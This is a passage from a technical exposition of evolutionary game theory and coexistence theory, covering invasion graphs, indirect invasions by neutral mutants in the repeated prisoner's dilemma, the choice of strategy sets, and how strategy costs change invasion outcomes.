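When wins equal losses, P stays constant and the population cycles forever on the orbit where it started. In Madec and Gjini's model, the corresponding case is λ_ij = −λ_ji for every pair, which makes Q always zero. A large μ brings their strains close to this case, because the term with μ then dominates the invasion fitness and has opposite signs for the two strains in a pair. *Pneumococcus and the stress-gradient hypothesis* (2022) reports that in this limit the shares oscillate and more strains persist, whereas a small μ leads to steady mixtures of fewer strains.

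Opposite signs alone do not produce cycles, which need a loop of winners, as in rock–paper–scissors. When each strain changes a host's susceptibility to all other strains by the same factor, λ_ij = μ(α_j − α_i), so the strain with the lowest α grows fastest in every mixture and excludes all the others. Madec and Gjini expected complex coexistence even in this case.

### Coexisting pairs that do not form a coexisting trio

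In rock–paper–scissors with large wins, three strategies coexist although no two of them can. The opposite also happens. Consider the game with this payoff matrix:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Every pairwise invasion fitness is positive, so each pair of strategies coexists, in this case at equal shares. But Strategies 2 and 3 each earn 2.5 in their mixture, while Strategy 1 earns only 1 against either. Strategy 1 therefore has an invasion fitness of −1.5 against the mixture and cannot invade it.

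Strategy 1 also dies out if it starts common. At any mixture, the average of f₂ and f₃ exceeds f₁ by x₁ + 1.5(x₂ + x₃), which is at least 1. The ratio of x₁ to √(x₂x₃) therefore shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least 1, and since √(x₂x₃) is at most one half, x₁ falls to zero.

Replacing both 5s with 1s leaves every sign unchanged, but all three strategies then coexist at a third each. They coexist only while these two entries are below 2. Above 2, Strategies 2 and 3 do so well together that Strategy 1 dies out, and the arrows in a pairwise diagram don't show this. Madec and Gjini note that when λ_ij = λ_ji for every pair, as here, Q never falls over time. In this game Q is 0 for any strategy alone, 0.5 when Strategy 1 is paired with either of the others, and 2.5 for Strategies 2 and 3.

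Le, Garcia-Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the invader-driven replicator dynamics*, worked out how far this can go when each strategy has a single invasion fitness λ_i, whoever the resident is. If all these numbers are positive, every pair coexists. In a larger mixture, though, a strategy persists only if its λ_i exceeds

Q = (k − 1) / (1/λ₁ + … + 1/λ_k),

where λ₁ to λ_k belong to the k strategies that survive. A survivor's share is 1 − Q/λ_i. To find the survivors, rank the strategies from the highest λ to the lowest and add them one at a time until the next one falls below Q.

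Suppose that four strategies have invasion fitnesses of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. For the strongest three, Q is 0.511, which is above the fourth's invasion fitness, so the fourth dies out and the others settle at shares of 49, 36 and 15 per cent. The fourth would make up a third of the population if it were paired with only the strongest. All six pairs and all four trios can coexist, but the four together cannot. Knowing which pairs and trios coexist is therefore not enough to determine whether all four do.

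Le and colleagues calculated that if the λ_i are drawn at random between 0 and 1, an average of about √(2N) out of N strategies survive, or about 10 out of 50 and 20 out of 200. Experiments are needed to determine whether real communities are this selective. Biologists have used microbes to test how well the outcomes of pairs predict those of trios.

### Invasion graphs

Hofbauer and Schreiber (2022), in *Permanence via invasion graphs*, asked when the signs of invasion fitness determine whether species coexist, counting invasions into mixtures as well as into single residents. They defined coexistence as permanence, meaning that from any starting point with all species present, each species' population eventually stays above some fixed positive level. They also required permanence to hold under small changes to the equations.

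An invasion graph has a point, or vertex, for each community that can persist with at least one species missing. An arrow leads from community S to a different community T if two conditions hold:

- every species that is in T but not in S can invade S;
- no species that is in S but not in T can invade T.

An arrow thus marks a possible transition from S to T. Several species may arrive at once, and several may be lost.

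For the three-strategy game above, the invasion fitnesses are as follows, with zeros for the residents:

| Resident community | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | +5 |
| 3 | +1 | +5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | +2.5 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Arrows lead from each single strategy to the pairs that contain it, and from {1}, {1,2} and {1,3} to {2,3}. No arrow leaves {2,3}, so the population ends there. The upper three rows are the pairwise comparisons. The lower three are for invasions into mixtures, but in a matrix game they follow from the sizes of the entries in the upper rows.

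Hofbauer and Schreiber proved that if the graph has no cycles, meaning no path of arrows that returns to its starting point, all the species coexist permanently exactly when each community in the graph that lacks some species can be invaded by at least one of them. In the example, Strategy 1 cannot invade {2,3}, so the three strategies do not coexist permanently. If the 5s are replaced with 1s, Strategy 1 has an invasion fitness of +0.5 against {2,3}, and all three coexist permanently.

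The theorem rests on what happens when some species is close to extinction. The population then moves among the smaller communities in the direction of the arrows. If the arrows form no cycle, it must eventually stop at one of these communities, but it cannot remain there if a missing species can always invade. If they form a cycle, the population may go round indefinitely and come closer to extinction each time, as in the outward spiral of rock–paper–scissors. The graph for that game is a loop through Rock, Paper and Scissors, and a missing strategy can invade at every point of it whether the population spirals in or out, so the outcome again depends on the sizes of the invasion rates.

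It is enough to check the −i communities, in which every missing species except possibly species i has negative invasion fitness. In Lotka–Volterra models, where each species' growth rate depends linearly on the numbers of the others, finding these communities and the signs of invasion fitness requires solving only linear equations. This works even if the populations cycle, because their average numbers over time equal those at the equilibrium.

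The number of invasion growth rates rises quickly with the number of species. Spaak and Schreiber (2023), in *Building modern coexistence theory from the ground up*, note that ten species can have up to 5,120. A matrix game with ten strategies has 90 pairwise invasion fitnesses, and a computer can calculate all its other invasion fitnesses from these.

In a Lotka–Volterra model of six competing plant species, with interactions estimated from field experiments, species 4 excludes species 6 when the two compete alone, and species 6 excludes species 5. Yet in the full model, all the species except species 3 coexist. Species 5 cannot invade the community of species 1, 2 and 6, but it can once species 4 has joined. A tournament between pairs would predict the wrong outcome, because species 4 helps species 5 only through its effect on the others.

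Hofbauer and Schreiber also applied their theorem to three species of microbes competing for one nutrient in a tank. In the simpler tank described earlier, a successful invader always replaced the resident. In this tank, each species' growth levels off as the nutrient becomes plentiful, and the outflow rises and falls regularly around an average of 0.4675. When the outflow varies by 0.3 either way, the invasion graph has no cycles and all three species coexist. Species 3 is lost if the variation rises to 0.325, and species 2 is lost if it drops to 0.275. At 0.2, only species 3 is left. The computed graphs matched the simulations in each case.

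*Coexistence and extinction in flow-kick systems* (Schreiber, 2025) extends the theorem to populations that change smoothly between sudden disturbances, such as a harvest or a yearly die-off. The condition for permanence is still that there are no cycles and that every community with missing species can be invaded by at least one of them. Invasion fitness now averages over the growth between disturbances and the losses during them.

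Schreiber's example is a model of five grassland plants, based on experiments in Ireland, with a 90-day growing season followed by a die-off. Without die-offs, all five species coexist. Schreiber then made the die-off harsher for white clover than for the rest. When it killed 78 per cent of the white clover and 26 per cent of the others, ribwort plantain disappeared first. At 86 and 33 per cent, red clover also disappeared. White clover itself disappeared only in the most extreme case, with losses of 99.9 and 75 per cent. It had been helping the plantain and the red clover, directly and through other species, so the damage to white clover harmed them more than it harmed white clover.

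Mathematicians have no general method for graphs with complicated cycles, though they can handle simple ones by comparing sizes, such as the product of wins and the product of losses. Spaak and Schreiber point out that ecologists rarely observe such cycling in nature, although models often produce it.

### Where these results stop

The matrix result depends on payoffs that change linearly with the shares. Games among larger groups break this assumption. Suppose that individuals meet in groups of three, and that a mutant earns 1 less than a resident would in its place if the other two are residents, 3 more if one of them is a mutant, and 1 less if both are. At a mutant share x, the mutants' advantage is

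−(1 − x)² + 6x(1 − x) − x² = −1 + 8x − 8x².

Invasion analysis considers only populations that are almost all residents or almost all mutants. The mutant's invasion fitness among residents is −1, and the resident's among mutants is +1, which suggests that the resident will replace the mutant. This happens if the mutants start below 15 per cent. Above that share, the population settles at 85 per cent mutants. The 3 that causes this does not appear in either invasion fitness.

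More generally, if the payoff matrix varies with the strategies' shares, subtracting a constant from a column still leaves the replicator dynamics unchanged, and the constant can differ from one mixture to the next. *On Zero-sum Game Representation for Replicator Dynamics* (2025) proves that suitable adjustments can turn any replicator equation into a zero-sum game, in which one strategy's gain always equals another's loss. The invasion fitnesses determine the matrix entries only where a single strategy makes up the whole population.

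A changing population size adds another unknown. In a Lotka–Volterra model, let y_j be the number of species j divided by the number it would reach alone, let Y be the sum of all the y_j, and let b_i be the growth rate of species i in an empty habitat. The growth rate of species i can then be written as

b_i(1 − Y) + Σ_j λ_ij y_j.

If all species have the same b, the first term affects everyone equally, and their relative shares follow the replicator equation at a speed that depends on Y. If b differs between species, the pairwise invasion fitnesses no longer determine the outcome. For example, with the invasion fitnesses from the game in which Strategy 1 died out, species 1 still dies out if every species has b = 10, but all three coexist if species 1 has b = 3 and the others keep 10. Species 2 and 3 together are more numerous than either would be alone (Y = 4/3), and this crowding harms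 a slow-growing species less.

The matrix result is only approximate in a finite population, because players don't play against themselves. In the group of ten players from the previous section, the advantage of ALLD over ALLC is 4/3. The same calculation with invasion fitnesses in place of payoffs gives 10/9. The difference between the two values is inversely proportional to the number of possible opponents, so it approaches zero as the population grows.

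Even with two types, growth rates when rare can fail to predict the outcome if invasion fitness varies across space. In *Backward bifurcations in spatial replicator models*, Freire, Gjini and Madec (2026) let the two invasion fitnesses vary from place to place while individuals move about at random, and calculated each type's growth rate when it is rare across the whole habitat. In one simulation, type 1 has an invasion fitness of −0.3 everywhere, while type 2 has 0.5 at one end of the habitat and −1.5 at the other. The habitat-wide growth rates are −0.30 for type 1 and 0.15 for type 2, so type 2 should exclude type 1. It does if type 1 starts at 20 per cent everywhere. If type 1 starts at 50 per cent, it persists at the end where type 2 cannot invade it, and the two coexist. Freire and colleagues showed that this kind of coexistence requires at least one of the local invasion fitnesses to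 change sign across the habitat.

Invasion graphs also require the sign of a missing species' invasion fitness to be the same for every way a given community can persist. Replicator equations and Lotka–Volterra models satisfy this, but other models may not. Richard McGehee and Robert Armstrong found a model in which a second predator could invade when the first predator and its prey were cycling but not when they were at their unstable equilibrium. Permanence is also a demanding standard, since species that fail it may still coexist as long as no large disturbance pushes them into another stable state.

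Finally, the theorem requires that no missing species have an invasion fitness of exactly zero. The repeated donation game violates this condition because TFT and ALLC are neutral mutants of each other. The theorem therefore does not apply to ALLD, TFT and ALLC, even though their payoffs form an ordinary matrix.

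## Neutral mutants and indirect invasions

TFT and ALLC are neutral towards each other, so their entry in a pairwise table is zero. A neutral mutant can still become more common by chance, however, and this changes the population that the next mutant meets. A mutant that would have failed before may then be able to invade. Game theorists call this an indirect invasion.

### From tit-for-tat to defection

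In the repeated donation game from the first section, a rare defector among TFT players earns 0.3 while everyone else earns 2. If ALLC has drifted to a share z, the defector earns 0.3(1 − z) + 3z and the others still earn 2, so the defector earns more once z exceeds 1.7/2.7, or about 63 per cent.

Drift fairly often produces enough ALLC players to make the population vulnerable to defectors. If one individual changes at a time, a neutral mutant's descendants have probability 1/k of reaching k individuals before dying out, by the same argument that gives a fixation probability of 1/N. In a population of 100, where the threshold is about 63 ALLC players, about one ALLC mutant in 63 has enough descendants to reach it.

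Invading is still not the same as taking over. In the replicator equation for the three strategies, the growth rate of TFT's share works out as

x_D(1.8x_T − 0.1),

where x_D and x_T are the shares of ALLD and TFT. Whenever defectors are present, TFT gains ground if its share is above 1/18 and loses ground if it is below, however the rest of the population divides between ALLC and ALLD. If defectors arrive when ALLC has 80 per cent, they climb to about 30 per cent by exploiting the unconditional cooperators. They then run short of victims, and TFT drives them out, which leaves ALLC with about 31 per cent. In an infinite population defectors win only if ALLC has drifted above 17/18, or 94 per cent. In a small one, luck can take them the rest of the way from a lower starting point.

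### From defection to cooperation

ALLD also has a neutral mutant, suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT), the player from the first section that defects once and then copies its opponent. STFT would cooperate if its opponent did so first. García and van Veelen pair it with a strategy they call CTFT, which cooperates in the first two rounds whatever happens and then copies its opponent. When TFT meets STFT, they take turns defecting for the whole game. CTFT prevents this by cooperating in the second round despite STFT's first defection, so both players cooperate from that round on.

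A CTFT player among defectors loses 0.19 over its two wasted rounds. Against STFT it earns −0.1 + 1.8 = 1.7. Since ALLD and STFT players earn nothing from one another, CTFT can invade once drift has raised STFT's share of the population above 0.19/1.89, or about 10 per cent.

This changes the earlier result for a population of 10,000, which stayed at ALLD because TFT had to grow to more than 550 players against selection. STFT needs to reach about 1,000 players, but selection does not oppose its growth, so about one STFT mutant in 1,000 gets there.

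### Robustness against indirect invasions

Neutral stability does not distinguish a tie that lets defectors in from one that never matters. van Veelen (2012), in *Robustness against indirect invasions*, defined a condition that does. A strategy is robust against indirect invasions if

- no mutant can invade it, either outright or by the tie-break, and
- no chain of neutral mutants, each neutral towards the one before, ends at a strategy that some further mutant can invade.

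Robustness is stricter than neutral stability, since it rules out indirect invasions, and looser than evolutionary stability, since it allows neutral mutants that don't open the way for other strategies to invade. GRIM, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects forever, is such a mutant of TFT. The two are neutral towards each other, just as ALLC and TFT are, but a defector earns only 0.3 against either, so drift between them never allows defectors to invade. If the available strategies are ALLD, TFT and GRIM, TFT is robust although it is not an ESS. Adding ALLC makes TFT only neutrally stable.

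van Veelen proved that a strategy is robust exactly when it belongs to a minimal evolutionarily stable set, which consists of the strategy and all the neutral mutants that drift can reach from it. The replicator equation brings a population back to such a set after a small disturbance.

| Condition | Neutral mutants | What they may lead to | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionarily stable | none | – | the population returns to the strategy |
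| Robust against indirect invasions | allowed | only other robust strategies | it returns to the set |
| Neutrally stable | allowed | possibly a successful invasion | it stays nearby but need not return |

In *Robustness Against Indirect Invasions in Asymmetric Games*, Narang and Shaiju extended the result to games in which players have different roles and a continuous range of actions. In one of their examples, each action adds a fixed amount to the player's payoff, whatever the other players do, and two actions add the same amount. A population can drift between those two actions forever, and no third action gains from the drift.

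### Why the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no robust strategy

The full set of strategies for the repeated game contains every rule that picks a move from the history of play. García and van Veelen (2016) proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* that if the game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium in this set has a neutral mutant that gives a second mutant an advantage. The same holds for equilibria that mix finitely many strategies.

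Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, explain the reasoning in two cases. If players cooperate in equilibrium, the threat of punishment must deter them from defecting. Nobody defects in equilibrium, so nobody carries out the threat, and a mutant that has lost the ability to punish earns what everyone else earns. If this mutant spreads by drift, an exploiter can invade. If players always defect, nobody finds out how the others would respond to cooperation, so a mutant that would return it is neutral. If this mutant spreads, a strategy that cooperates first can invade. This second path needs a minimum continuation probability, which is 1/3 in the donation game above.

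The proof depends on behaviour that is never observed. If players sometimes defect by mistake, TFT players do carry out their threats to retaliate, and ALLC no longer ties with TFT. The ties in the theorem arise in a game without errors, and mistakes change which mutants are neutral. García and van Veelen mention that win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, does better than TFT when players make occasional mistakes. Unconditional defectors can still invade it.

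Graser and colleagues also asked what happens if a player can leave its partner after any round and find a new one. TFT is then no longer an equilibrium, because a mutant can defect once, leave, and do the same to the next partner. Every remaining equilibrium is still open to indirect invasion, and the option to leave adds a way to invade always defecting that works at any continuation probability. A mutant that defects and then leaves is neutral among defectors, since its next partner will defect as well. Once such leavers have taken over, a strategy that defects in the first round and cooperates with any partner who stays can invade, because nobody stays long enough to exploit it. In simulations with 100 players, average cooperation over a wide range of benefits and continuation probabilities was 42 per cent higher with the option to leave than without it, though the exact figure depends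 on the range.

### Simulated populations

The theorem establishes that a path out exists, but not whether evolution finds it or how long that takes. To find out, García and van Veelen simulated populations whose strategies were finite automata. An automaton is a list of states, each of which specifies a move and which state to go to next, depending on the opponent's move. ALLD needs one state and TFT needs two. With no limit on the number of states, automata can approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as desired.

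Every generation, the program paired all players at random for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were those of the donation game above with 1 added to each. The continuation probability was 0.75, so games lasted four rounds on average. The program then drew each member of the next generation with probability proportional to payoff. One newborn in 10,000 mutated, by gaining or losing a state, changing the move in a state, or changing a transition between states. A series of these mutations can turn any automaton into any other. The first generation consisted entirely of defectors.

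There are infinitely many strategies, so it is impossible to test a resident against every mutant. García and van Veelen therefore calculated the most that any opponent could earn against a given automaton. At a continuation probability of 0.9, an opponent facing a TFT player who is about to cooperate can collect at most 20 from then on, by always cooperating. If TFT is about to defect, the most is 17, because the opponent can cooperate once for a payoff of −1 and then collect 0.9 × 20. Defecting on a cooperative TFT player brings at most 3 + 0.9 × 17 = 18.3, which is less than 20, so no strategy earns more against TFT than TFT itself does.

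They also had to distinguish real changes of strategy from the constant appearance of mutants that failed to spread. They counted the population as being at a strategy if at least 90 per cent of it played that strategy, and otherwise recorded the two or three most common strategies that together reached 90 per cent. For every departure from an equilibrium, they checked whether the mutants involved were neutral, advantageous or disadvantageous. A run of neutral mutants followed by an advantageous one counted as a single indirect invasion. With a much higher threshold, every passing mutant would count as a change, while a much lower one would hide equilibria in which two strategies coexist.

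Large populations spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria and cycled between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the transitions in populations above 500, and for up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000. In smaller populations, disadvantageous mutants also succeed by chance, so more of the transitions go against selection.

These cycles are easy to miss in short runs. García and van Veelen note that in 1993 David Fogel evolved automata of up to eight states from a population of defectors and saw cooperation emerge. Most of his runs lasted 200 generations and none more than about 1,000, which was too short to show whether cooperation would later collapse. Kristian Lindgren's 1991 runs lasted up to 90,000 generations and showed cycles.

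García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies would not end the cycles, since the theorem covers every deterministic rule, including uncomputable ones. That seems right about whether cooperation can collapse, but it leaves open the average level of cooperation, which depends, as they say, on which mutants appear and how often. In their simulations, changing one transition turns TFT into an automaton that always cooperates. Going from ALLD to STFT takes more changes, because the one-state automaton must first gain a state. A different mutation scheme would make it easier to leave some equilibria and harder to leave others. Small costs for extra states would also break the ties, although van Veelen and Garcia (2012) found in *In and out of Equilibrium II* that almost neutral mutants can then have the same effect.

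### The choice of strategies

Adding or removing a single strategy can thus change whether the others count as robust. TFT is robust on one list of three strategies but open to indirect invasion on another. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* finds two equilibria, Forgiver and Grim, that remain stable under mutation, and attributes part of that stability to its restricted strategy space.

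García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, measured the effect for ALLD, TFT and ALLC, the three strategies used throughout the literature. All three look at most at the opponent's last move. Such a strategy specifies what to do in the first round, after cooperation, and after defection, so there are eight deterministic strategies of this kind. García and Traulsen simulated 20 players who imitated one another, with a selection intensity of 1 and a mutation probability of 0.001, and compared the three strategies with the full set of eight.

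Cooperation evolved in both cases, but using the short list of strategies overestimated how much. García and Traulsen call the difference "modest but noticeable". Some of the added strategies were also common. One of them, which cooperates once and then always defects, could be about as abundant as ALLD. Under very strong selection, TFT and ALLD were again the most abundant, and the other strategies mattered more when selection was weaker.

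Part of the bias exists even without selection. When there is no selection and mutations are rare, a population spends equal time at each strategy on the list. Populations of TFT or ALLC always cooperate and populations of ALLD never do, so the short list gives an average cooperation rate of two-thirds. The average across the eight strategies is one half, because each strategy has a mirror image that cooperates wherever it defects.

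García and Traulsen therefore propose that a model should include all computationally equivalent strategies, meaning all those that use the same information and memory, so that evolution can determine which ones matter. A strategy that is rare in the long run may still belong in the model, since a population can pass through it on the way to or from a common one. An explanation of why a behaviour evolved is also stronger if it shows why similar behaviours of equal complexity did not.

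Including every possible strategy does not settle which list of strategies is right, as the example of punishment shows. Players in a group can contribute to a common pot, defect by keeping their money, or stay out and collect a fixed payment. In the original model, which has four strategies, some contributors also pay to fine defectors, and these punishers are the most abundant type in the long run. If every player may choose separately whether to punish contributors, defectors and those who stay out, there are 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies, and cooperation collapses. If those who stay out can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain, and the original result returns under strong selection. The right list depends on the situation being modelled, in this case on whether someone who stays home from a hunt can know who did their share.

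Reputation provides a second example. Players decide whether to help someone according to that person's standing, and a social norm determines how each act changes the helper's standing. When everyone must use the same cooperative norm, there are four strategies, and cooperation persists. When players can also differ in their norms, there are 64 combinations of strategy and norm, and cooperation collapses through neutral drift in a population of 50, because players who behave the same way but hold different norms earn the same payoff. Other reputation-based strategies can prevent this kind of collapse. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* models players who contribute to a public good and also help one another individually. Defectors eventually invade cooperators who judge others by only one of these activities, with the help of intermediate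 strategies, but do not invade cooperators who judge by both.

García and Traulsen recommend using the larger strategy set to check the conclusions of the three-strategy model, without rejecting that model. They suggest finding the important strategies numerically, then analysing a smaller group by hand. Critics may object to including behaviours that nobody observes, such as defectors who punish cooperators, but García and Traulsen reply that modelling these behaviours can reveal whether they are irrelevant. They also accept that a model with a complete set of strategies may still omit important features of reality.

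The harder limit is the number of possible strategies. If a strategy can also depend on its own last move, as win-stay, lose-shift does, there are 32 deterministic strategies instead of eight. If it can depend on the last three rounds, there are 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, which is too many to compare every pair. Robert Axelrod explored this set in 1987 with populations of 20. García and Traulsen propose specifying only how a model encodes strategies and letting mutation explore the rest, as in the automaton simulations, though this means replacing exact analysis with computation. They see a similar role for reinforcement learning, in which AI agents learn from rewards, because its strategies come from a description of the possible situations and actions instead of a researcher's shortlist. The results can still depend on settings of the learning algorithm that are unrelated to the game.

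## How a cost outside the game decides an invasion

Indirect invasions depend on ties, and two strategies with equal payoffs in the game stay tied only if they also have equal costs outside it, meaning costs a player bears whoever its partner is. Unlike an ALLC player, a TFT player has to notice and remember what its partner did. If that takes even a little energy, TFT earns less than ALLC wherever everyone cooperates, and ALLC spreads by selection instead of drift.

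Let k_i be the cost of carrying strategy i. An individual with strategy i that meets strategy j has a net payoff of Π(i,j) − k_i, and the invasion fitness of a mutant M among residents R becomes

s_R(M) = [Π(M,R) − Π(R,R)] − (k_M − k_R).

If the payoffs tie, the term in square brackets is zero and the strategy with the lower cost wins, however small the difference in cost, so the tie-break in the definition of an ESS is never used. If the payoffs differ, the costs reverse the result only when the extra cost of the higher-payoff strategy exceeds its payoff advantage.

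A cost that is the same for two strategies cancels when their payoffs are compared. TFT and GRIM, the strategy that defects forever after one defection, each need two internal states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A cost per state therefore leaves them neutral towards each other, but it puts both at a disadvantage to ALLC, which needs only one state.

Subtracting a constant from a column of the payoff matrix leaves the dynamics unchanged, but a cost lowers a row, and this does change them. There is a limit to what it can do, though. If we add the invasion fitness of M among R to that of R among M, the costs drop out:

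s_R(M) + s_M(R) = Π(M,R) + Π(R,M) − Π(R,R) − Π(M,M).

Two strategies can coexist only if this sum is positive, and they can resist each other only if it is negative. A cost outside the game can therefore end coexistence or remove an invasion barrier, but it can't turn coexistence into mutual resistance or the reverse. In the hawk–dove game, if growing weapons costs Hawks k, their share at equilibrium falls from V/C to (V − 2k)/C, and they disappear when k reaches half the value of the resource.

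### Where the costs come from

Van Veelen and Garcia assigned strategies a cost outside the game for their complexity, which for automata usually means the number of internal states. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, interpret the cost of TFT as the resources a player uses to remember its opponent's last move.

Gathering information can also be costly. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) compares individuals who learn what their opponents want with individuals who don't. The learners can apply what they know about an opponent to situations new to both of them. They keep their advantage if the cost of the extra thinking is small enough, which in the formula means that the payoff difference exceeds the difference in costs.

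Physical traits have a cost to maintain or use. Jadoul, Hersh and colleagues (2025), in *An evolutionary model of rhythmic accelerando in animal vocal signalling*, assume that the faster an animal's calls speed up, the greater the cost to the animal. Bacteria that make toxins grow more slowly as a result, and biologists can measure this in the laboratory.

### Tit-for-tat with a cost

In the repeated donation game, let TFT cost k and the other two strategies nothing. The invasion fitnesses become:

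| Mutant | among ALLD | among TFT | among ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | −1.7 + k | +1 |
| TFT | −0.1 − k | 0 | −k |
| ALLC | −1 | +k | 0 |

ALLC now beats TFT only because of the cost k. With k = 0.05, which is 2.5 per cent of what a TFT player earns against other TFT players, ALLC grows from 1 per cent of a cooperating population to 62 per cent in about 100 units of time, at which point defectors can invade.

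TFT also finds it harder to replace defectors. Its invasion barrier against ALLD is

(0.1 + k)/1.8,

which rises from 0.056 to 0.083 at k = 0.05. The denominator stays the same because it is the sum in which costs cancel.

When all three strategies are present, TFT's advantage over ALLC is 0.9x_D − k, where x_D is the share of defectors and k is the cost of being able to retaliate. A TFT player loses 0.1 to each defector it meets and an ALLC player loses 1, so retaliating saves 0.9 per defector. At k = 0.05, TFT does better than ALLC only if defectors make up more than 5.6 per cent of the population. Below that share, the population gradually loses its TFT players, which keep defectors in check.

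All three strategies earn the same at one mixture (5.6 per cent ALLD, 37 per cent TFT and 57 per cent ALLC), but this mixture is unstable in an infinite population without mutation. A population near it swings between more and less cooperation, and the swings grow until TFT becomes too rare to recover. ALLD then takes over, as it does from almost every other starting mixture. Toupo and colleagues found the same in their version of the game, which goes on forever. Without a cost, nearly every population ends up cooperating, but with any positive cost, ALLD wins. They point out that almost any small change to the equations destroys the line of neutral mixtures of TFT and ALLC.

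### When a small cost is invisible

Finite populations are more forgiving. ALLC has the same advantage k over TFT at every frequency, so the N − 1 advantages in the formula for the ratio of two fixation probabilities add up to (N − 1)k. A single ALLC player is then

exp(β(N − 1)k)

times as likely to replace TFT as a single TFT player is to replace ALLC. With ten players and β = 1, this ratio is 1.09 for a cost of 0.01, 1.6 for 0.05 and 90 for 0.5. A cost is nearly invisible as long as β(N − 1)k is well below 1, because chance then matters much more than selection in deciding which of the two strategies takes over.

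The shares of time below come from Fudenberg and Imhof's chain of uniform populations, again with β = 1 and equal mutation rates.

| Population size N | Cost k | β(N − 1)k | Time at ALLD | Time at TFT | Time at ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 28% | 64% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 30% | 63% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 35% | 56% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 17% | 82% | 1% |
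| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 26% | 72% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 4.95 | 61% | 36% | 3% |

With ten players, a cost of k = 0.5 raises the fixation probability of ALLC among TFT players from 0.1 to 0.40 and lowers that of TFT among defectors from 0.20 to 0.05. At k = 0.05 the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.18, so the population behaves much as it does without a cost.

The same cost of 0.05 has a much larger effect among 100 players, where it raises ALLD's share of time from 17 to 61 per cent. In a population of 1,000, it raises that share from about half to more than 99 per cent. The effect of a cost therefore depends heavily on the population size and the selection intensity. Van Veelen and Garcia reached a similar conclusion for repeated games with small complexity costs, where the average level of cooperation can lie anywhere between zero and its level without costs, depending on how small the costs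 are and how large the population is.

### Cycles with a costly tit-for-tat

The best-known model with such a cost is the one by Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*. Each encounter lasts ten rounds. In each round, a player earns 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0.1 for cooperating with a defector. TFT pays a complexity cost c once per encounter, so the total payoffs are:

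| | against ALLD | against TFT | against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| TFT | 9.1 − c | 30 − c | 30 − c |
| ALLC | 1 | 30 | 30 |

ALLC earns c more than TFT in a population of TFT players, and ALLD earns 20 more than ALLC in a population of ALLC players. When c > 0, ALLD is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the three, and it is strict. In a mix of TFT and ALLD players, TFT earns more only if its share exceeds (0.9 + c)/16.9, which is 5.3 per cent without a cost and 11.2 per cent if c = 1. Defection should win by the usual reasoning for infinite populations.

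Finite populations in the model instead cycle from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back. Because of the cost, selection now drives the step from TFT to ALLC, though only slowly if c is small. If chance carries TFT past its barrier often enough, the population can still spend almost all its time at TFT, even though TFT isn't a Nash equilibrium. This result is not a general explanation of cooperation because, as García and Traulsen object, the set of three strategies is biased towards cooperation.

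Mutation can also sustain cooperation in an infinite population. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak found that when every strategy mutates into every other, some combinations of c and the mutation rate produce a permanent cycle. To find out which of these mutations were necessary, Toupo and colleagues allowed only one at a time, for example from TFT to ALLC but not back. Each of the six possible mutations produced a permanent cycle for some values of c and the mutation rate, and the cycle always ran in the same direction.

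When the only mutation was from TFT to ALLC, a high cost and a high mutation rate together let ALLD take over from almost any starting point. At other costs and mutation rates, the population could also cycle or settle at a steady mixture, both with substantial cooperation. ALLD was still stable at these values, so the outcome depended on where the population started.

A finite population may cycle even where the equations predict a steady mixture. Bladon and colleagues showed how this happens in the ten-round game above. In an infinite population, the swings die down as it approaches the mixture, but in a finite one, random births and deaths keep disturbing the mixture, and each disturbance sets off new swings at roughly the same frequency. Oscillations in a simulation are therefore not proof that the underlying equations have a permanent cycle.

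### Costs on continuous traits

If an individual with trait value x pays a cost k(x), a mutant with trait y pays k(y) − k(x) more than a resident does. This difference comes off its invasion fitness, which changes the three quantities used to classify a singular strategy:

- the selection gradient D(x) falls by k′(x), the slope of the cost;
- the slope of D, which decides convergence stability, falls by k″(x), the rate at which the cost gets steeper;
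- the second derivative with respect to the mutant's trait, which decides evolutionary stability, also falls by k″(x).

A cost that rises in a straight line has k″ = 0. It moves the singular strategy but cannot change its type. A cost that gets steeper makes the singular strategy more stable in both senses, while one that levels off makes it less stable. The continuous snowdrift game shows all three cases:

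| Game | Extra cost | Singular strategy | Slope of D | Second derivative | At the singular strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.6 | −4 | −1 | attracts and resists invasion |
| 1 | 0.8x | 0.4 | −4 | −1 | attracts and resists invasion |
| 1 | 1.2x − 0.6x² | 0.43 | −2.8 | 0.2 | attracts, but mutants invade |
| 2 | none | 0.6 | −2.4 | 0.4 | attracts, but mutants invade |
| 2 | 0.3x² | 0.48 | −3 | −0.2 | attracts and resists invasion |

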